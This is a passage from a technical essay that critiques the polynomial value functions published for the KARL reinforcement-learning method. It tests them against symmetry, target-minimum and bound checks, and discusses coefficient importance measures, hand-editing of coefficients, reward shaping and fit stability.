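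A program can remove this source of error by adding the mirror image of every recorded step to the data before it fits the tensor. If the action grid is also symmetric, SKVI's regressions give zero for every odd term, apart from rounding.

The double well has the same symmetry only approximately, so the 3.20y in its polynomial doesn't show that the fit is wrong. Reversing x, y and u changes the sign of every term in its equations apart from the random ones. The same disturbance v₂ enters both equations, as xv₂ in one and 0.5v₂ in the other. It tends to push x and y in the same direction when x is positive and in opposite directions when x is negative, and the reversal doesn't preserve this pattern. As a result, the expected next value of xy contains a term proportional to x, so an even term in the value function can produce an odd one.

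The Lorenz equations are symmetric under the same reversal, but the target has positive x and y. The cost is therefore not symmetric, so the test doesn't apply to that value function.

### Is the target the best place to be?

In the linear, fluid-flow and Lorenz systems, a controller that starts at the target can stay there forever at zero cost, while every other state incurs a cost immediately. Ignoring the entropy term, the true value function must therefore have its minimum at the target.

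The first version's fluid-flow polynomial has its minimum at about (−0.01, 0.01, 0.53), where its value is −375, or 42 lower than at the target. The term −157.57z causes this. It passes the mirror test, because reversing x and y doesn't affect it, but it makes a small positive z look better than z = 0.

If we ignore the entropy term, which should change the result only slightly, we can calculate the cost-to-go exactly for states with x = y = 0. The best action there is to do nothing, since any push adds cost and disturbs a system that is returning to rest on its own. z then decays at a known rate. With a time step of 0.01, which the paper states alongside the Lorenz parameters, the cost-to-go exceeds the target's by z² / (1 − 0.99e^(−0.02)), or about 33.8z².

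| z (with x = y = 0) | Exact value above the target's | First version's polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | −41 |
| 1 | 34 | −8 |
| 2 | 135 | 283 |
| 3 | 304 | 872 |

The polynomial is too low for small z and too high for large z. A different discount factor would not correct these errors, because the exact coefficient on z would still be zero and the exact coefficient on z² would be at most about 51 at this time step.

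States like z = 1 with no oscillation are unlikely to appear often in the data, though, because the third equation keeps pulling z towards x² + y². The polynomial does much better on states where z equals x² + y². Its minimum there is within about 0.1 of the origin, and it correctly gives the uncontrolled oscillation a worse value than rest.

A reader can also check the size of that difference. On the uncontrolled cycle, the step cost is always 2, so doing nothing forever costs 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. The best controller can't do worse than that, so no state on the cycle should be more than about 200 above the target. The polynomial gives differences between 147 and 278 around the cycle, with an average of 212. Its scale is roughly right, but it overestimates the cost for much of the cycle.

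The revised version's Lorenz polynomial fails the target test more clearly. The slope at a minimum is zero in every direction, but at the target it is about (−257, −410, 189), so the predicted cost would fall if x and y were slightly larger and z slightly smaller. The curvature in z is about −9.9, when it should be at least 2 because the step cost alone contributes (z − 27)².

The entropy term can't easily explain a slope this steep. It may move the minimum of the Lorenz value function somewhat, because actions are penalized so lightly that the agent can act very randomly. But the controller can stay at the target without penalty, so the target's true value is at most about zero, and no state's value can be below −461.5. The gradient's magnitude is about 520 per unit, and the system's variables range over tens of units. If the slope stayed the same for just one unit, the value would fall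 by more than the largest possible drop between any two states.

This error would affect the controller's actions. With a time step of 0.01, a push of u = 10 raises the next x by 0.1. At a slope of −257, that lowers the estimated cost-to-go by about 26, while the push adds only 0.1 in control cost. Unless the curvature in x is extremely large, a one-step lookahead at the target will score this push much better than doing nothing, even though doing nothing is the right action.

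The polynomial may still be useful further from the target. The origin is about 30 units away, and staying there forever would have a cost of 87,300, so true differences across the system can be far larger than the error near the target. Uncontrolled Lorenz trajectories circle the target but rarely come close to it, so a regression on such data can fit the surrounding states well and still get the slope at the target wrong.

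### Far from the data

At (4, 0, 8), the revised fluid-flow polynomial is about −513. That is about 253 lower than at the target, so by this formula a strongly disturbed flow would be much better than a calm one.

The entropy term alone gives a lower limit of −461.5, which rules out the value of −513. The step cost at (4, 0, 8) is 16 + 64 = 80 even if the controller does nothing, so the true value must be at least −381.5, whatever the dynamics are.

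The dynamics raise the limit much further. The rate of change of z is −z + x² + y², and the last two terms are never negative, so no controller can make z shrink faster than it would under the −z term alone. With a starting value of z = 8 and a time step of 0.01, the z² part of the cost alone adds up to at least 64 × 33.8, or about 2,160. Subtracting the largest possible entropy bonus leaves about 1,700, so the polynomial's value is too low by more than 2,200.

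The state (4, 0, 8) is far outside the uncontrolled cycle. Least squares fits the polynomial to the recorded states and does not constrain it elsewhere. Far from the origin, the highest-order terms dominate, because going from x = 1 to x = 4 multiplies x² by 16 but x⁴ by 256. A small error in an order-4 coefficient may therefore be harmless on the cycle and still determine the value at (4, 0, 8). The first version's order-2 polynomial is safer here because its quadratic part is positive in every direction, so it grows without bound as the state moves away. At (4, 0, 8) it gives about 11,500, which is on the right side of the limit but may be far too high.

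SKVI considers only one step ahead when choosing an action, so a false low region far away has no direct effect on an agent that stays near the target. But if a disturbance pushes the agent outwards, the polynomial may slope down towards the false region, and the agent will then choose actions that take it further out. The false region can also affect training, because the target for each recorded state depends on the estimated value of its next state. For states at the edge of the data, some of the 101 actions may lead outside it.

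A reader can search for such regions using only the printed formula, the cost function and three settings. For each state on a grid, they compute the step cost with no action, subtract 461.5, and compare the result with the polynomial. If the polynomial is lower, its value at that state is impossible. The test catches only gross errors, and would have missed both the misplaced minimum in the first version and the slope at the Lorenz target.

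## Which state variables matter, according to the coefficients?

In the workshop version of their paper, Rozwood and colleagues call KARL "input-output" interpretable, meaning that it shows how inputs tend to affect outputs. Ranking the terms by coefficient size is the obvious way to use this, though the ranking depends on the units and the choice of origin. In the first version's fluid-flow polynomial, the largest coefficients are 267.93 on x², 173.22 on y², −157.57 on z and 149.42 on z². Even a corrected ranking describes the estimated cost of a state rather than what the controller does there.

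### Units and origin

Changing the units of the state variables can reorder the coefficients by size. The first trolley's value function was 1.5x², with x in metres. In centimetres, every position is a number 100 times as large, so the same function is 0.00015x². The coefficient is 10,000 times smaller, although the trolley behaves as before. The coefficient of an x²y term would shrink by a factor of 10,000 if only x switched to centimetres, and by a factor of a million if both variables did.

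Moving the origin changes the polynomial's lower-order coefficients without changing the value of any state. On the uncontrolled fluid-flow cycle, z stays at 1, so 1 is a reasonable origin for z. Substituting z = 1 + s turns −157.57z + 149.42z² into 141.27s + 149.42s² plus a constant, so the linear coefficient changes sign. The coefficient on x also changes, from 22.59 to −4.57, because the xz term now contributes to it. In the revised version's order-4 polynomial, the same substitution changes the coefficient on z from −1.47 to about 98.

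A linear coefficient is the slope at the origin, so it changes when the origin moves. Only the coefficients of the highest-order terms stay the same.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) describes a more general form of this problem. A function with interactions between variables can be split into separate effects and interaction effects in more than one way. A polynomial's coefficients are unique for a given origin, but moving the origin can change the split. If z is measured from 1 instead of 0, part of the interaction term −27.16xz becomes an effect of x alone.

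### Spread over visited states

A term can only make one state's value differ from another's if the term itself varies. A better measure of its importance is therefore

|wⱼ| × (standard deviation of φⱼ over the visited states).

Changing the units now makes no difference, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the coefficient shrinks. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes two similar measures, one using the variance of each component and the other its average absolute distance from its mean.

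The uncontrolled cycle is a convenient example, because the point (x, y) moves around its circle at constant speed while z stays fixed.

| Term | Coefficient | Standard deviation of the term | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 267.93 | 0.354 | 94.7 |
| y² | 173.22 | 0.354 | 61.2 |
| xy | −80.52 | 0.354 | 28.5 |
| xz | −27.16 | 0.707 | 19.2 |
| x | 22.59 | 0.707 | 16.0 |
| y | −8.01 | 0.707 | 5.7 |
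| yz | 6.29 | 0.707 | 4.4 |
| z | −157.57 | 0 | 0 |
| z² | 149.42 | 0 | 0 |

The terms with the third and fourth largest coefficients rank last in importance, but only on the cycle. Suppose instead that a good controller keeps the state near the target, so that x, y and z vary independently around zero, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The z term then has an importance of 15.8, and the x² term only 3.8. So the z term, which wrongly moves the minimum away from the target, is the most influential term near the target.

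Measuring each term's spread separately also makes sense only if the terms vary independently. On the cycle, the x² term has a spread of 94.7, but the whole value function has a spread of only 44. Because x² + y² = 1, the y² term falls whenever the x² term rises and cancels most of the change. Such correlations can also make the coefficients unstable.

### Variance shares

The variable x appears in four of the ten terms, so a reader who wants one number for x has to combine them. Functional ANOVA does this by splitting the function into an average, a part for each variable alone and a part for each combination. With z fixed at 1, this gives

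V(x, y) = f₀ + f_x(x) + f_y(y) + f_xy(x, y),

where f₀ = E[V], f_x(x) = E[V | x] − f₀, f_y(y) = E[V | y] − f₀, and f_xy is whatever remains. If x and y are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of V. The share Var(f_x) / Var(V) is the Sobol index of x.

Enouen and Liu (2025) explain in *InstaSHAP* that dividing variance into shares this way fails when the variables are correlated. They consider the best existing alternative to be replacing each variance with a covariance, Cov(V, f_x). These shares still add up to 100%, but some can be negative.

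The results for the fluid-flow polynomial differ greatly between the two cases. The first row below uses x and y values drawn independently from the cycle, and the second uses x and y pairs as they occur on it.

| How x and y vary | x alone | y alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| Together on the cycle | 58% | 58% | −16% |

On the cycle, x determines y², so the parts for x and y each include the effect of both squares. Although the coefficient on y² is positive, larger values of y² go with lower costs on average because they imply smaller values of x².

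Correcting for this double counting takes 58 percentage points away from the interaction part, and the product xy adds 42, leaving −16%. Enouen and Liu call the first effect redundancy and the second synergy, and criticise the covariance method for mixing them. A reader who saw only the −16% might conclude that x and y merely duplicate each other, although the xy term accounts for a good part of the variation.

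### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory and divide the value of one particular state among its variables. The method reveals the variables one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. Enouen and Liu give an equivalent rule that is easier to apply, in which each variable receives its own part of the functional ANOVA plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to.

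For a linear function with independent variables, the Shapley value of variable i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), a result that Bordt and von Luxburg credit to Lundberg and Lee. The standard deviation of this value across states is the coefficient times the variable's spread, so the two measures agree in this simple case.

In general, the result depends on what stands in for a variable before the method reveals it. The baseline method uses a fixed reference value. The marginal method draws the missing variables from the data without regard to the known ones, and the conditional method draws them from data that match the known ones. For the state (0.6, 0.8, 1), which lies on the cycle and has a value of −177.4, they give the following, apart from rounding:

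| Method | Compared with | x | y | z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The target | 82.5 | 87.6 | −13.8 | 156.4 |
| Marginal | The cycle's average | −59.6 | 3.6 | 0 | −56.0 |
| Conditional | The cycle's average | −28.7 | −27.3 | 0 | −56.0 |

The baseline calculation needs no data. Because the target is the origin, it splits each term's contribution equally among the variables in that term, so x and y would each get half of x²y even though x has the higher power. It measures how much each variable adds to the penalty for being away from the target, which is a natural thing to ask about a controller.

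The marginal method evaluates the polynomial at combinations such as x = y = 0.9, which never occur on the cycle and where the fit may be poor. Enouen and Liu object that both this method and the baseline method overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. But someone reading a formula often wants to understand its algebra. The conditional method can give credit to a variable missing from the formula, merely because it is correlated with one the formula contains.

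Enouen and Liu also prove that Shapley values are fully reliable only for functions without interactions. They suggest training a model without interactions and checking whether it is as accurate as the original. With KARL, a reader can skip this test and look at the coefficients on xy, xz and yz instead.

Bordt and von Luxburg point out another limitation, which matters more for control. A Shapley value depends on the state in question but not on the states immediately around it, so it is unrelated to the gradient. The controller's choice depends on this gradient because an action moves the system to a nearby state.

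### From value to action

In the fluid-flow system, the action appears only in the equation for y. Over a short time step dt,

y′ ≈ y + dt · (x + 0.1y − 0.1yz + u).

A slightly larger u raises the discounted future cost at a rate of γ · dt · ∂V/∂y. It also raises the control cost Ru² at a rate of 2Ru. At the best action these two rates cancel, which gives

u* ≈ −γ · dt · (∂V/∂y) / (2R).

For the first version's polynomial, ∂V/∂y = −8.01 − 80.52x + 346.44y + 6.29z. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and dt = 0.01,

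u* ≈ 0.04 + 0.40x − 1.71y − 0.03z.

A different time step would multiply all four numbers by the same factor. SKVI samples its actions around this value, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 if α = 1.

Six of the polynomial's ten terms have disappeared because they don't contain y, including the largest, 267.93x². A push changes y first, and y changes x only afterwards, so the effect of the x² term within one step is proportional to dt². The term would add about 0.013x to the action, compared with 0.40x from −80.52xy.

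With x and y drawn independently from the cycle, x alone accounts for 63% of the variance in value. On the same cycle, it accounts for only 5% of the variance in u*, and y accounts for the other 95%.

This affects how people should simplify such a formula. In the revised version, Rozwood and colleagues suggest filtering out terms by a threshold or by expert knowledge. A threshold of 100 on the raw coefficients would keep −157.57z, which has no first-order effect on the action, and remove −80.52xy, the only term that makes the action depend noticeably on x. Their example of expert knowledge is that forcing y had more impact than forcing other components in their fluid-flow simulations. That fits the calculation above, but it follows from where the control acts and can't be inferred from the sizes of the coefficients.

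We can also check the action formula itself near the target, where the fluid-flow equations are almost linear. Solving the linear problem with the same costs and discount gives about u = 0.11x − 0.78y. The published polynomial has the right signs and the right variable, y, as the more important one, but the action it gives is more than twice as strong. This may be partly because the polynomial has to fit a much wider region.

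In the double well, the action enters both equations, so the controller responds to the sum of the value function's slopes in x and y. The revised version's polynomial has coefficients of 8.41 on x², 24.49 on y² and 1.23 on xy, and the best action is proportional to −(18.05x + 50.21y + 2.90). The controller therefore reacts almost three times as strongly to y as to x, even though x is the variable with the two wells.

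The approximation is less reliable when actions are only lightly penalized, because the controller may push so hard that the slope changes within a single step. In the fluid-flow case, correcting for this and for the system's own movement only changes the action to about 0.38x − 1.69y, ignoring the small terms. In the Lorenz system, with the earlier versions' control weight of 0.001, the formula would overestimate the best push at the target about ninefold. The formula doesn't apply to SAKC, whose actor is a neural network.

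### Costs, dynamics and discounting in one number

Each coefficient in a value function depends on what the designer penalises, how the system moves and how much later penalties count, so a large coefficient does not necessarily reflect a strong preference. The trolley in the table shows how these influences can be confused. Its next position is ax + u, and the penalty for moving it is always u².

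| Cost of position | a | γ | Value function | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 2/3 | 1.50x² | −0.50x |
| x² | 1 | 0.99 | 1.62x² | −0.62x |
| x² | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.13x² | −0.26x |
| 1.35x² | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.50x² | −0.30x |

The first and last rows have the same value function, but the last has a 35% higher penalty on position. The rail's tendency to return the trolley to the mark and the different discount factor exactly offset the increase. The first three rows have identical penalties but different coefficients.

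In the fluid-flow polynomial, the coefficient of −80.52 on xy lowers the estimated cost of states where x and y have the same sign. The cost function does not reward matching signs. The effect comes from the flow's rotation. When the signs match, the rotation is about to turn x into y, which the controller can push against directly. When they differ, it is about to turn y into x, which the controller can only reach indirectly.

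The penalties also depend on units. Setting every weight to 1, as the first version does for this system, penalizes one unit of x as much as one unit of z, whatever those units are.

### Changing the coefficients without changing the policy

Designers use potential-based reward shaping to speed up learning by giving the agent extra feedback. They choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward or cost at each step.

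Over a run of T steps, nearly all of these additions cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this can't affect the best policy. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term vanishes as the run gets longer, and the second depends only on the starting state. So the value function becomes V − Φ, and every policy's total from a given starting state changes by the same amount.

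Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. Their theorem, as *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) presents it, also shows that an added reward must have this form to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. If runs can end, Φ must also be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

For the first trolley, suppose the designer chooses Φ(x) = 1.5x². (The rail has a finite length, so Φ is bounded.) The new step cost is

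x² + u² + (x + u)² − 1.5x² = 2(u + x/2)².

This is zero whenever the controller goes halfway to the mark, and positive otherwise. The best policy is the same as before, but its value function is now zero everywhere, so all the coefficients are zero. By any of the measures above, x has no importance for the value, although it still completely determines the action.

The slope formula for u* would fail here too, giving u = 0, because it assumes that the action affects the step cost only through Ru². After shaping, the information about which way to push is in the cost function instead of the value function, so a reader needs to see the cost function alongside the polynomial, as KARL's readers can.

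In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, though it rescales every coefficient. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) limits this claim to learning without regularisation, and KARL uses an entropy term. If a designer multiplies every cost by 10 but keeps α the same, the SKVI agent will act less randomly. Shaping with a potential doesn't have this side effect, since it shifts the totals for all actions in a state by the same amount.

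## What happens when a user edits a coefficient?

In the first version of their paper, Rozwood and colleagues replaced the ten-term fluid-flow polynomial with three much shorter ones and let the agent act on each. They used five random seeds and 50,000 steps.

| Value function | Average return | Loss against the full polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Full polynomial, ten terms | −1150.12 | |
| −300 + 200y² + 150z² | −1170.98 | 20.86 (1.8%) |
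| −300 + 300x² + 200y² | −1169.25 | 19.13 (1.7%) |
| 200y² | −1171.18 | 21.06 (1.8%) |

The value functions measure costs, but the returns measure rewards and are negative, so returns closer to zero are better. Runs with edited functions were less stable, but their returns were less than 2% worse. Rozwood and colleagues conclude that someone with expert knowledge of a system can simplify its value function with little loss of performance.

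The edits deleted some terms and rounded the surviving coefficients, for instance from 173.22 to 200 on y² and from 267.93 to 300 on x². Some of the deleted terms were mistakes, such as the four that the task's symmetry forbids and the −157.57z that puts the minimum in the wrong place.

The revised version drops this table but adds that a simpler function saves computation. This is true, though the saving is small. To act on 200y², the program needs only the y² row of the Koopman tensor, which is 30 of its 300 entries at order 2.

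### Why the three edits perform alike

All three edited functions contain 200y² and no other term with y, so their slope in y is 400y. To first order, this slope determines the best action, which is about u = −1.98y for all three. The x² and z² terms barely change this controller. The three edits in the table are therefore practically the same, and their returns, as expected, lie within 2 of each other.

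A more informative test would include an edit that could fail, such as −300 + 300x² + 150z², which keeps the largest coefficient and drops y. With an accurate tensor, its controller would barely push, and the flow would settle into its usual oscillation at a cost of 2 per step. Setting V = 0 should have the same result. The table includes neither function. It shows that a y² term is enough to control this flow, but not that a user could have picked out that term by its size, since the coefficient on x² is larger.

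The percentages may also understate the loss. SKVI chooses its actions at random around the best one, and if α = 1, this randomness lowers the reward by about 0.5 per step whichever function the agent uses. Over an episode of 2,000 steps, the reduction would total nearly 1,000, so a large part of the −1150 could come from randomness that no edit can change.

We can estimate the remaining part near the target, where the equations are almost linear. The action u = −1.98y incurs a total penalty about 24% higher than the full polynomial's action of 0.40x − 1.71y, averaged over starting directions and without discounting or random actions. Deleting −80.52xy accounts for about 15 percentage points of the increase, and rounding the y² coefficient up to 200 accounts for the rest. By this estimate, the two terms 173.22y² − 80.52xy would have done about as well as all ten, because they give almost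 the same action.

The estimate does not explain why the edited runs were less stable, because near the target u = −1.98y brings the flow to rest slightly faster than the full polynomial does.

### Deleting, refitting and constraining

The simplest edit is to set one coefficient to zero and leave the others unchanged. But a regression fits the coefficients jointly, and some of them offset each other. On the uncontrolled cycle, where z = 1, the terms 22.59x and −27.16xz add up to only −4.57x. If a user deletes the xz term because it looks unimportant, the combined slope of these terms in x changes from −4.57 to 22.59 on those states.

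Refitting the remaining coefficients avoids this problem, but it can cause a worse one. Suppose a user deletes 267.93x² and refits the rest to the full polynomial's values on the cycle. Since x² = 1 − y² there, the regression can replace the missing term exactly by adding 267.93 to the constant and subtracting 267.93 from the coefficient on y², which becomes −94.71. The refitted function matches the full polynomial everywhere on the cycle, but its controller is about u = +0.94y instead of −1.71y, so it amplifies the oscillation. Deleting x² without refitting would have left the controller almost unchanged. Real training data would cover more than the cycle, which would weaken this effect, but any strong correlation between terms has a similar effect.

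Thresholding automates deletion by removing every coefficient below a chosen size, so which terms it removes can depend on the units of the variables. LASSO, one of the regressions that Rozwood and colleagues propose for trimming a large dictionary, penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It sets some coefficients to zero and shrinks the others, which also affects control. If it halved every coefficient in the fluid-flow polynomial, the controller would push about half as hard.

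A user can also constrain a coefficient's sign. The revised version's Lorenz polynomial contains −12.81z², and its curvature in z at the target is −9.9, although the true curvature must be positive. Raising −12.81 to zero, without refitting, changes the curvature to about +15.7. Because the target is at z = 27, far from the origin, this also changes the slope in z there from 189 to 881, when it should be near zero. Before forbidding negative coefficients on z², the user would have to measure z from the target, so that the squared term controls the curvature there without affecting the slope.

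The regression can also include constraints. *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization* (2025) does this for sums of one-variable polynomials, and keeps the whole sum between two limits by bounding each polynomial separately. This method doesn't carry over directly to KARL's polynomials because they have product terms. A lower limit would still be useful, because it could rule out the impossibly low values that the revised fluid-flow polynomial gives far from the data.

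### Making an edit last

If training continues after an edit, SKVI will usually undo it. The rolling trolley's value function is 1.132x². If a user changes the coefficient to 5 and lets the program run, the next three passes give 1.208, 1.136 and 1.132. Each pass solves for the coefficients again, so the edit only affects the starting point.

To keep an edit, the user can stop training, hold the coefficient fixed in the regression, or remove the term from the dictionary. Changing the cost function is usually a better way to give the agent a different goal. Training then fits the coefficients to the new costs, and further training keeps them there.

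An edited value function also no longer predicts cost. The full fluid-flow polynomial gives the state (1, 0, 1), which lies on the uncontrolled cycle, a value 255 higher than the target's. The function 200y² gives both states a value of zero. It still works as part of a control rule, but an operator monitoring it for signs of trouble would see it drop to zero twice in every oscillation.

In SAKC, editing the polynomial after training doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The edit can affect the neural actor only through more training, and only slowly. In the revised version's settings, the copy of the coefficients that trains the action-value networks moves 0.5% of the way towards the current coefficients at each update. Even if the user holds the edited coefficient fixed, the copy needs about 138 updates to cover half the distance. The action-value networks then have to adjust to the copy,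 and the actor has to adjust to those networks. If the user doesn't hold the coefficient fixed, gradient steps pull it back towards the old action values.

### A bound on the lost return

There is a standard guarantee for agents that act on an inaccurate value function. Suppose that V̂ is within ε of the optimal value function V* in every state, and that the controller does its one-step lookahead with V̂ and an accurate model. Its discounted cost then exceeds the optimum by at most

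2γε / (1 − γ).

The proof compares the controller's action with the optimal action in the same state. Under V̂, the controller's action scores at least as high. Replacing V̂ with V* changes the value of each action's next state by at most ε, so under V* the controller's action can be worse by at most 2γε. The same loss can occur at every later step, discounted by another factor of γ each time, so the total loss is at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which gives the formula. The argument also works with KARL's entropy term if the agent uses the softmax policy.

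At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε. To apply it to the edit 200y², we can treat the full polynomial as if it were V* and add the constant that brings the two functions closest together, since adding a constant doesn't change the policy. The functions still differ by up to 156 on the uncontrolled cycle, so the bound limits the loss from the edit to about 31,000, far more than the 200 lost by doing nothing forever on the cycle.

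The bound would be just as useless for much smaller edits. It guarantees a loss of at most 21, the largest in the table, only if ε is at most about 0.11. If x ranges from −1 to 1, changing the coefficient on x² by 0.25, less than a thousandth of its size, makes ε larger than that.

The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst possible error at every step. In the fluid-flow system, an action u moves y by only 0.01u in one step. Two different actions therefore lead to almost the same next state, where the errors in V̂ are also almost the same and mostly cancel.

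A calculation based on the actions gives a much smaller number. For a given state, the total cost is close to a parabola in u, and an action that differs from the best one by δ adds about δ² to the cost at that step. The edits change the action by 0.40x + 0.27y, which is at most 0.48 inside the circle x² + y² = 1. They therefore add no more than 0.23 per step, or 23 in discounted total, as long as the state stays inside the circle. This is only an estimate of how much the edits lose relative to the original function, because it still treats the full polynomial as exact, which it isn't. But the user can compute it before running the agent, and it is the same for all three edits.

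### Editing tools for additive models

People have more experience editing additive models, which predict an outcome by adding up a separate curve for each variable, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of variables. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents an editor for these models called GAM Changer. A user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it or make it rise steadily. To make a section rise steadily, the program finds the rising curve that requires the smallest changes, giving more weight to ranges with more data.

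The editor shows how each change affects accuracy on validation cases, including for subgroups such as women. It also saves every edit with a note on the reason, and users can return to an earlier version. In one example, a physician flattened a dip in a model's estimate of children's sepsis risk for body temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The dip may have reflected treatment delays in the training data, and the physician worried that it would make sick children look healthier than they were.

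Editing a model to make it more plausible can make it less accurate. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes edits to an additive model of where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model's curve for groundwater depth assigned lower risk to very shallow groundwater, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and two of them had slid. After Hsiao and colleagues corrected several such curves, accuracy on test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of cases.

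They explain that the implausible curves had been compensating for information the model lacked, such as soil type. They describe one site that did not slide despite strong shaking and a nearby river. The original model classified it correctly, but for a physically wrong reason. After the edit, the model misclassified the site, although the reason was physically sensible. Value functions could have the same problem. The fluid-flow terms that symmetry forbids are errors, but they may partly offset other errors in the fit, so deleting only those terms won't necessarily improve the agent.

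*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) reports a more favourable case. A model that had learned to find convection in satellite images was edited by hand to find overshooting tops, domes that rise above the flat top of a strong storm cloud. The share of labelled pixels it found rose from 7.0% to 14.4%, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 51.9% to 48.7%. An overall skill score rose from 0.119 to 0.216. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the labels marked convection rather than overshooting tops.

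The same work warns that too much fine-tuning by hand makes a model worse. It recommends basing the first round of edits on the training data before looking at the validation data, and avoiding major changes based on a single example. Someone who adjusts a value function after watching a few runs faces the same risk.

Editing a coefficient in a value function changes the agent's actions, and therefore the states it reaches. The user has to run the agent again to measure the edit's effect, because old data may not cover the new states. For an additive classifier, a fixed set of test cases is enough, because the curves directly produce the predictions.

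### Editing the policy instead

Editing the policy is often an easier way to change behaviour. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) turn neural agents into short programs of if-else rules. One of these programs plays Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers. The game gives no reward for bringing divers to the surface, so the agent rarely did so. Kohler and colleagues added one line that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

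In Pong, one program sometimes followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two nearly always move together. The researchers replaced one variable name with another, without retraining the program. It played as well as before and no longer failed in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

The Seaquest line specifies the desired action directly. To get the same result by editing a value function, a user would have to work out which term raises the estimated value of being near the surface with a diver, and how large its coefficient must be to outweigh the other terms.

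Newer tools help people who don't program. In *InterPReT* (2026), users give a driving agent instructions in plain language, and the system rewrites the agent's policy and summarises its strategy. Some users picked up variable names from the summary. For example, after one summary used "border" for the sharpness of the next corner, a user asked for maximum speed whenever border was below 0.4. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets users write decision rules and have a program adjust the thresholds, but limits how far the program may depart from what the user wrote.

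Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, offer a procedure that would also suit value functions. Their program simplifies a decision-tree policy by removing the branches the agent uses least. After each batch of removals it runs the agent again and accepts the change only if the return is at least

min( max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), R_original − Δ ).

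Here Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, which the user sets as a percentage of the original return, and Φ is a floor for the whole process. The outer minimum keeps the requirement from rising when an edit improves the return. The program records each accepted edit with its measured effect.

If we apply this rule to each of KARL's three edits as a single step from the full polynomial, whether they pass depends on the tolerance. All three pass at 2%, which requires a return of at least −1173.12, and all three fail at 1%, which requires at least −1161.62.

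Returns can also vary too much for a few runs to be conclusive. In Ringer and Tokic's simulated spacecraft landing task, the average return was 236.5 for the original tree with 1,024 end points, 154.6 after pruning to 120, and 206.4 after pruning to 32. The spread around each average was roughly 90 to 150. Their plots include the return of an agent that acts at random. A row for V = 0 would give KARL's table a similar reference point, since SKVI would then choose its actions at random around zero.

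## How stable are the coefficients?

The two fluid-flow polynomials that Rozwood and colleagues published have very different coefficients.

| Term | First version, order 2 | Revised version, order 4 | Exact, near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 267.93 | 132.62 | about 96 |
| y² | 173.22 | 99.59 | about 78 |
| z² | 149.42 | 37.92 | about 34 |
| xy | −80.52 | −24.51 | about −22 |
| z | −157.57 | −1.47 | 0 |

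The last column gives the solution of the problem near the target, where the equations are almost linear. The solution uses a discount factor of 0.99, a time step of 0.01 and cost weights of 1, and leaves out the entropy term.

The order-4 coefficients are much closer to the exact solution. The controller they imply near the target is also closer, at about u = 0.12x − 0.99y, compared with 0.40x − 1.71y for the order-2 polynomial and 0.11x − 0.78y for the exact solution. The x² coefficients of the two polynomials measure somewhat different things. The order-2 polynomial has to use its x² term to fit the whole recorded region. In the order-4 polynomial, the higher-order terms can fit the outer states, so the x² coefficient can move towards the curvature at the target.

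The values changed less than the coefficients. On the uncontrolled cycle, the order-2 polynomial averages 212 above its value at the target, and the order-4 polynomial averages 164 above. This difference fell by 23%, while the coefficient on x² fell by half.

### How much of the change comes from the dictionary?

The training data also changed, from 30,000 steps in the first version to 45,000 (200 runs of 225 steps) in the revised one. The action dictionary had order 2 in both versions.

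We can calculate part of the dictionary's effect by assuming the order-4 polynomial is correct and approximating it with terms only up to order 2. As in the tensor regression, least squares shifts the effect of the missing terms to the remaining ones, by an amount that depends on the range of the data.

| Part of the order-4 polynomial | Range of the data | Best order-2 fit, without the constant | First version |
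|---|---|---|---|
| 132.62x² + 16.69x⁴ | −1 to 1 | 147x² | 267.93x² |
| 132.62x² + 16.69x⁴ | −3 to 3 | 261x² | 267.93x² |
| 99.59y² + 0.27y⁴ | −3 to 3 | 102y² | 173.22y² |
| −1.47z + 37.92z² + 7.88z³ + 0.08z⁴ | 0 to 2 | −21z + 62z² | −157.57z + 149.42z² |
| −1.47z + 37.92z² + 7.88z³ + 0.08z⁴ | 0 to 5 | −129z + 100z² | −157.57z + 149.42z² |

Leaving out z³ and z⁴ is enough to produce a large negative coefficient on z, so the short dictionary is a likely cause of the misplaced minimum in the first version. It could also explain the x² coefficient if the data reached about three times the radius of the cycle.

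Omitting the y⁴ term can't explain why the y² coefficient changed from 99.59 to 173.22, because the y⁴ coefficient in the order-4 polynomial is close to zero. The change of dictionary may still be responsible, because the dictionary also determines the Koopman tensor and therefore the regression targets. But the new data and settings could also have caused the change, and two fits aren't enough to separate these causes. That would require fitting both dictionaries to the same recorded steps with the same settings, which the published code makes possible.

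### Terms that nearly duplicate each other

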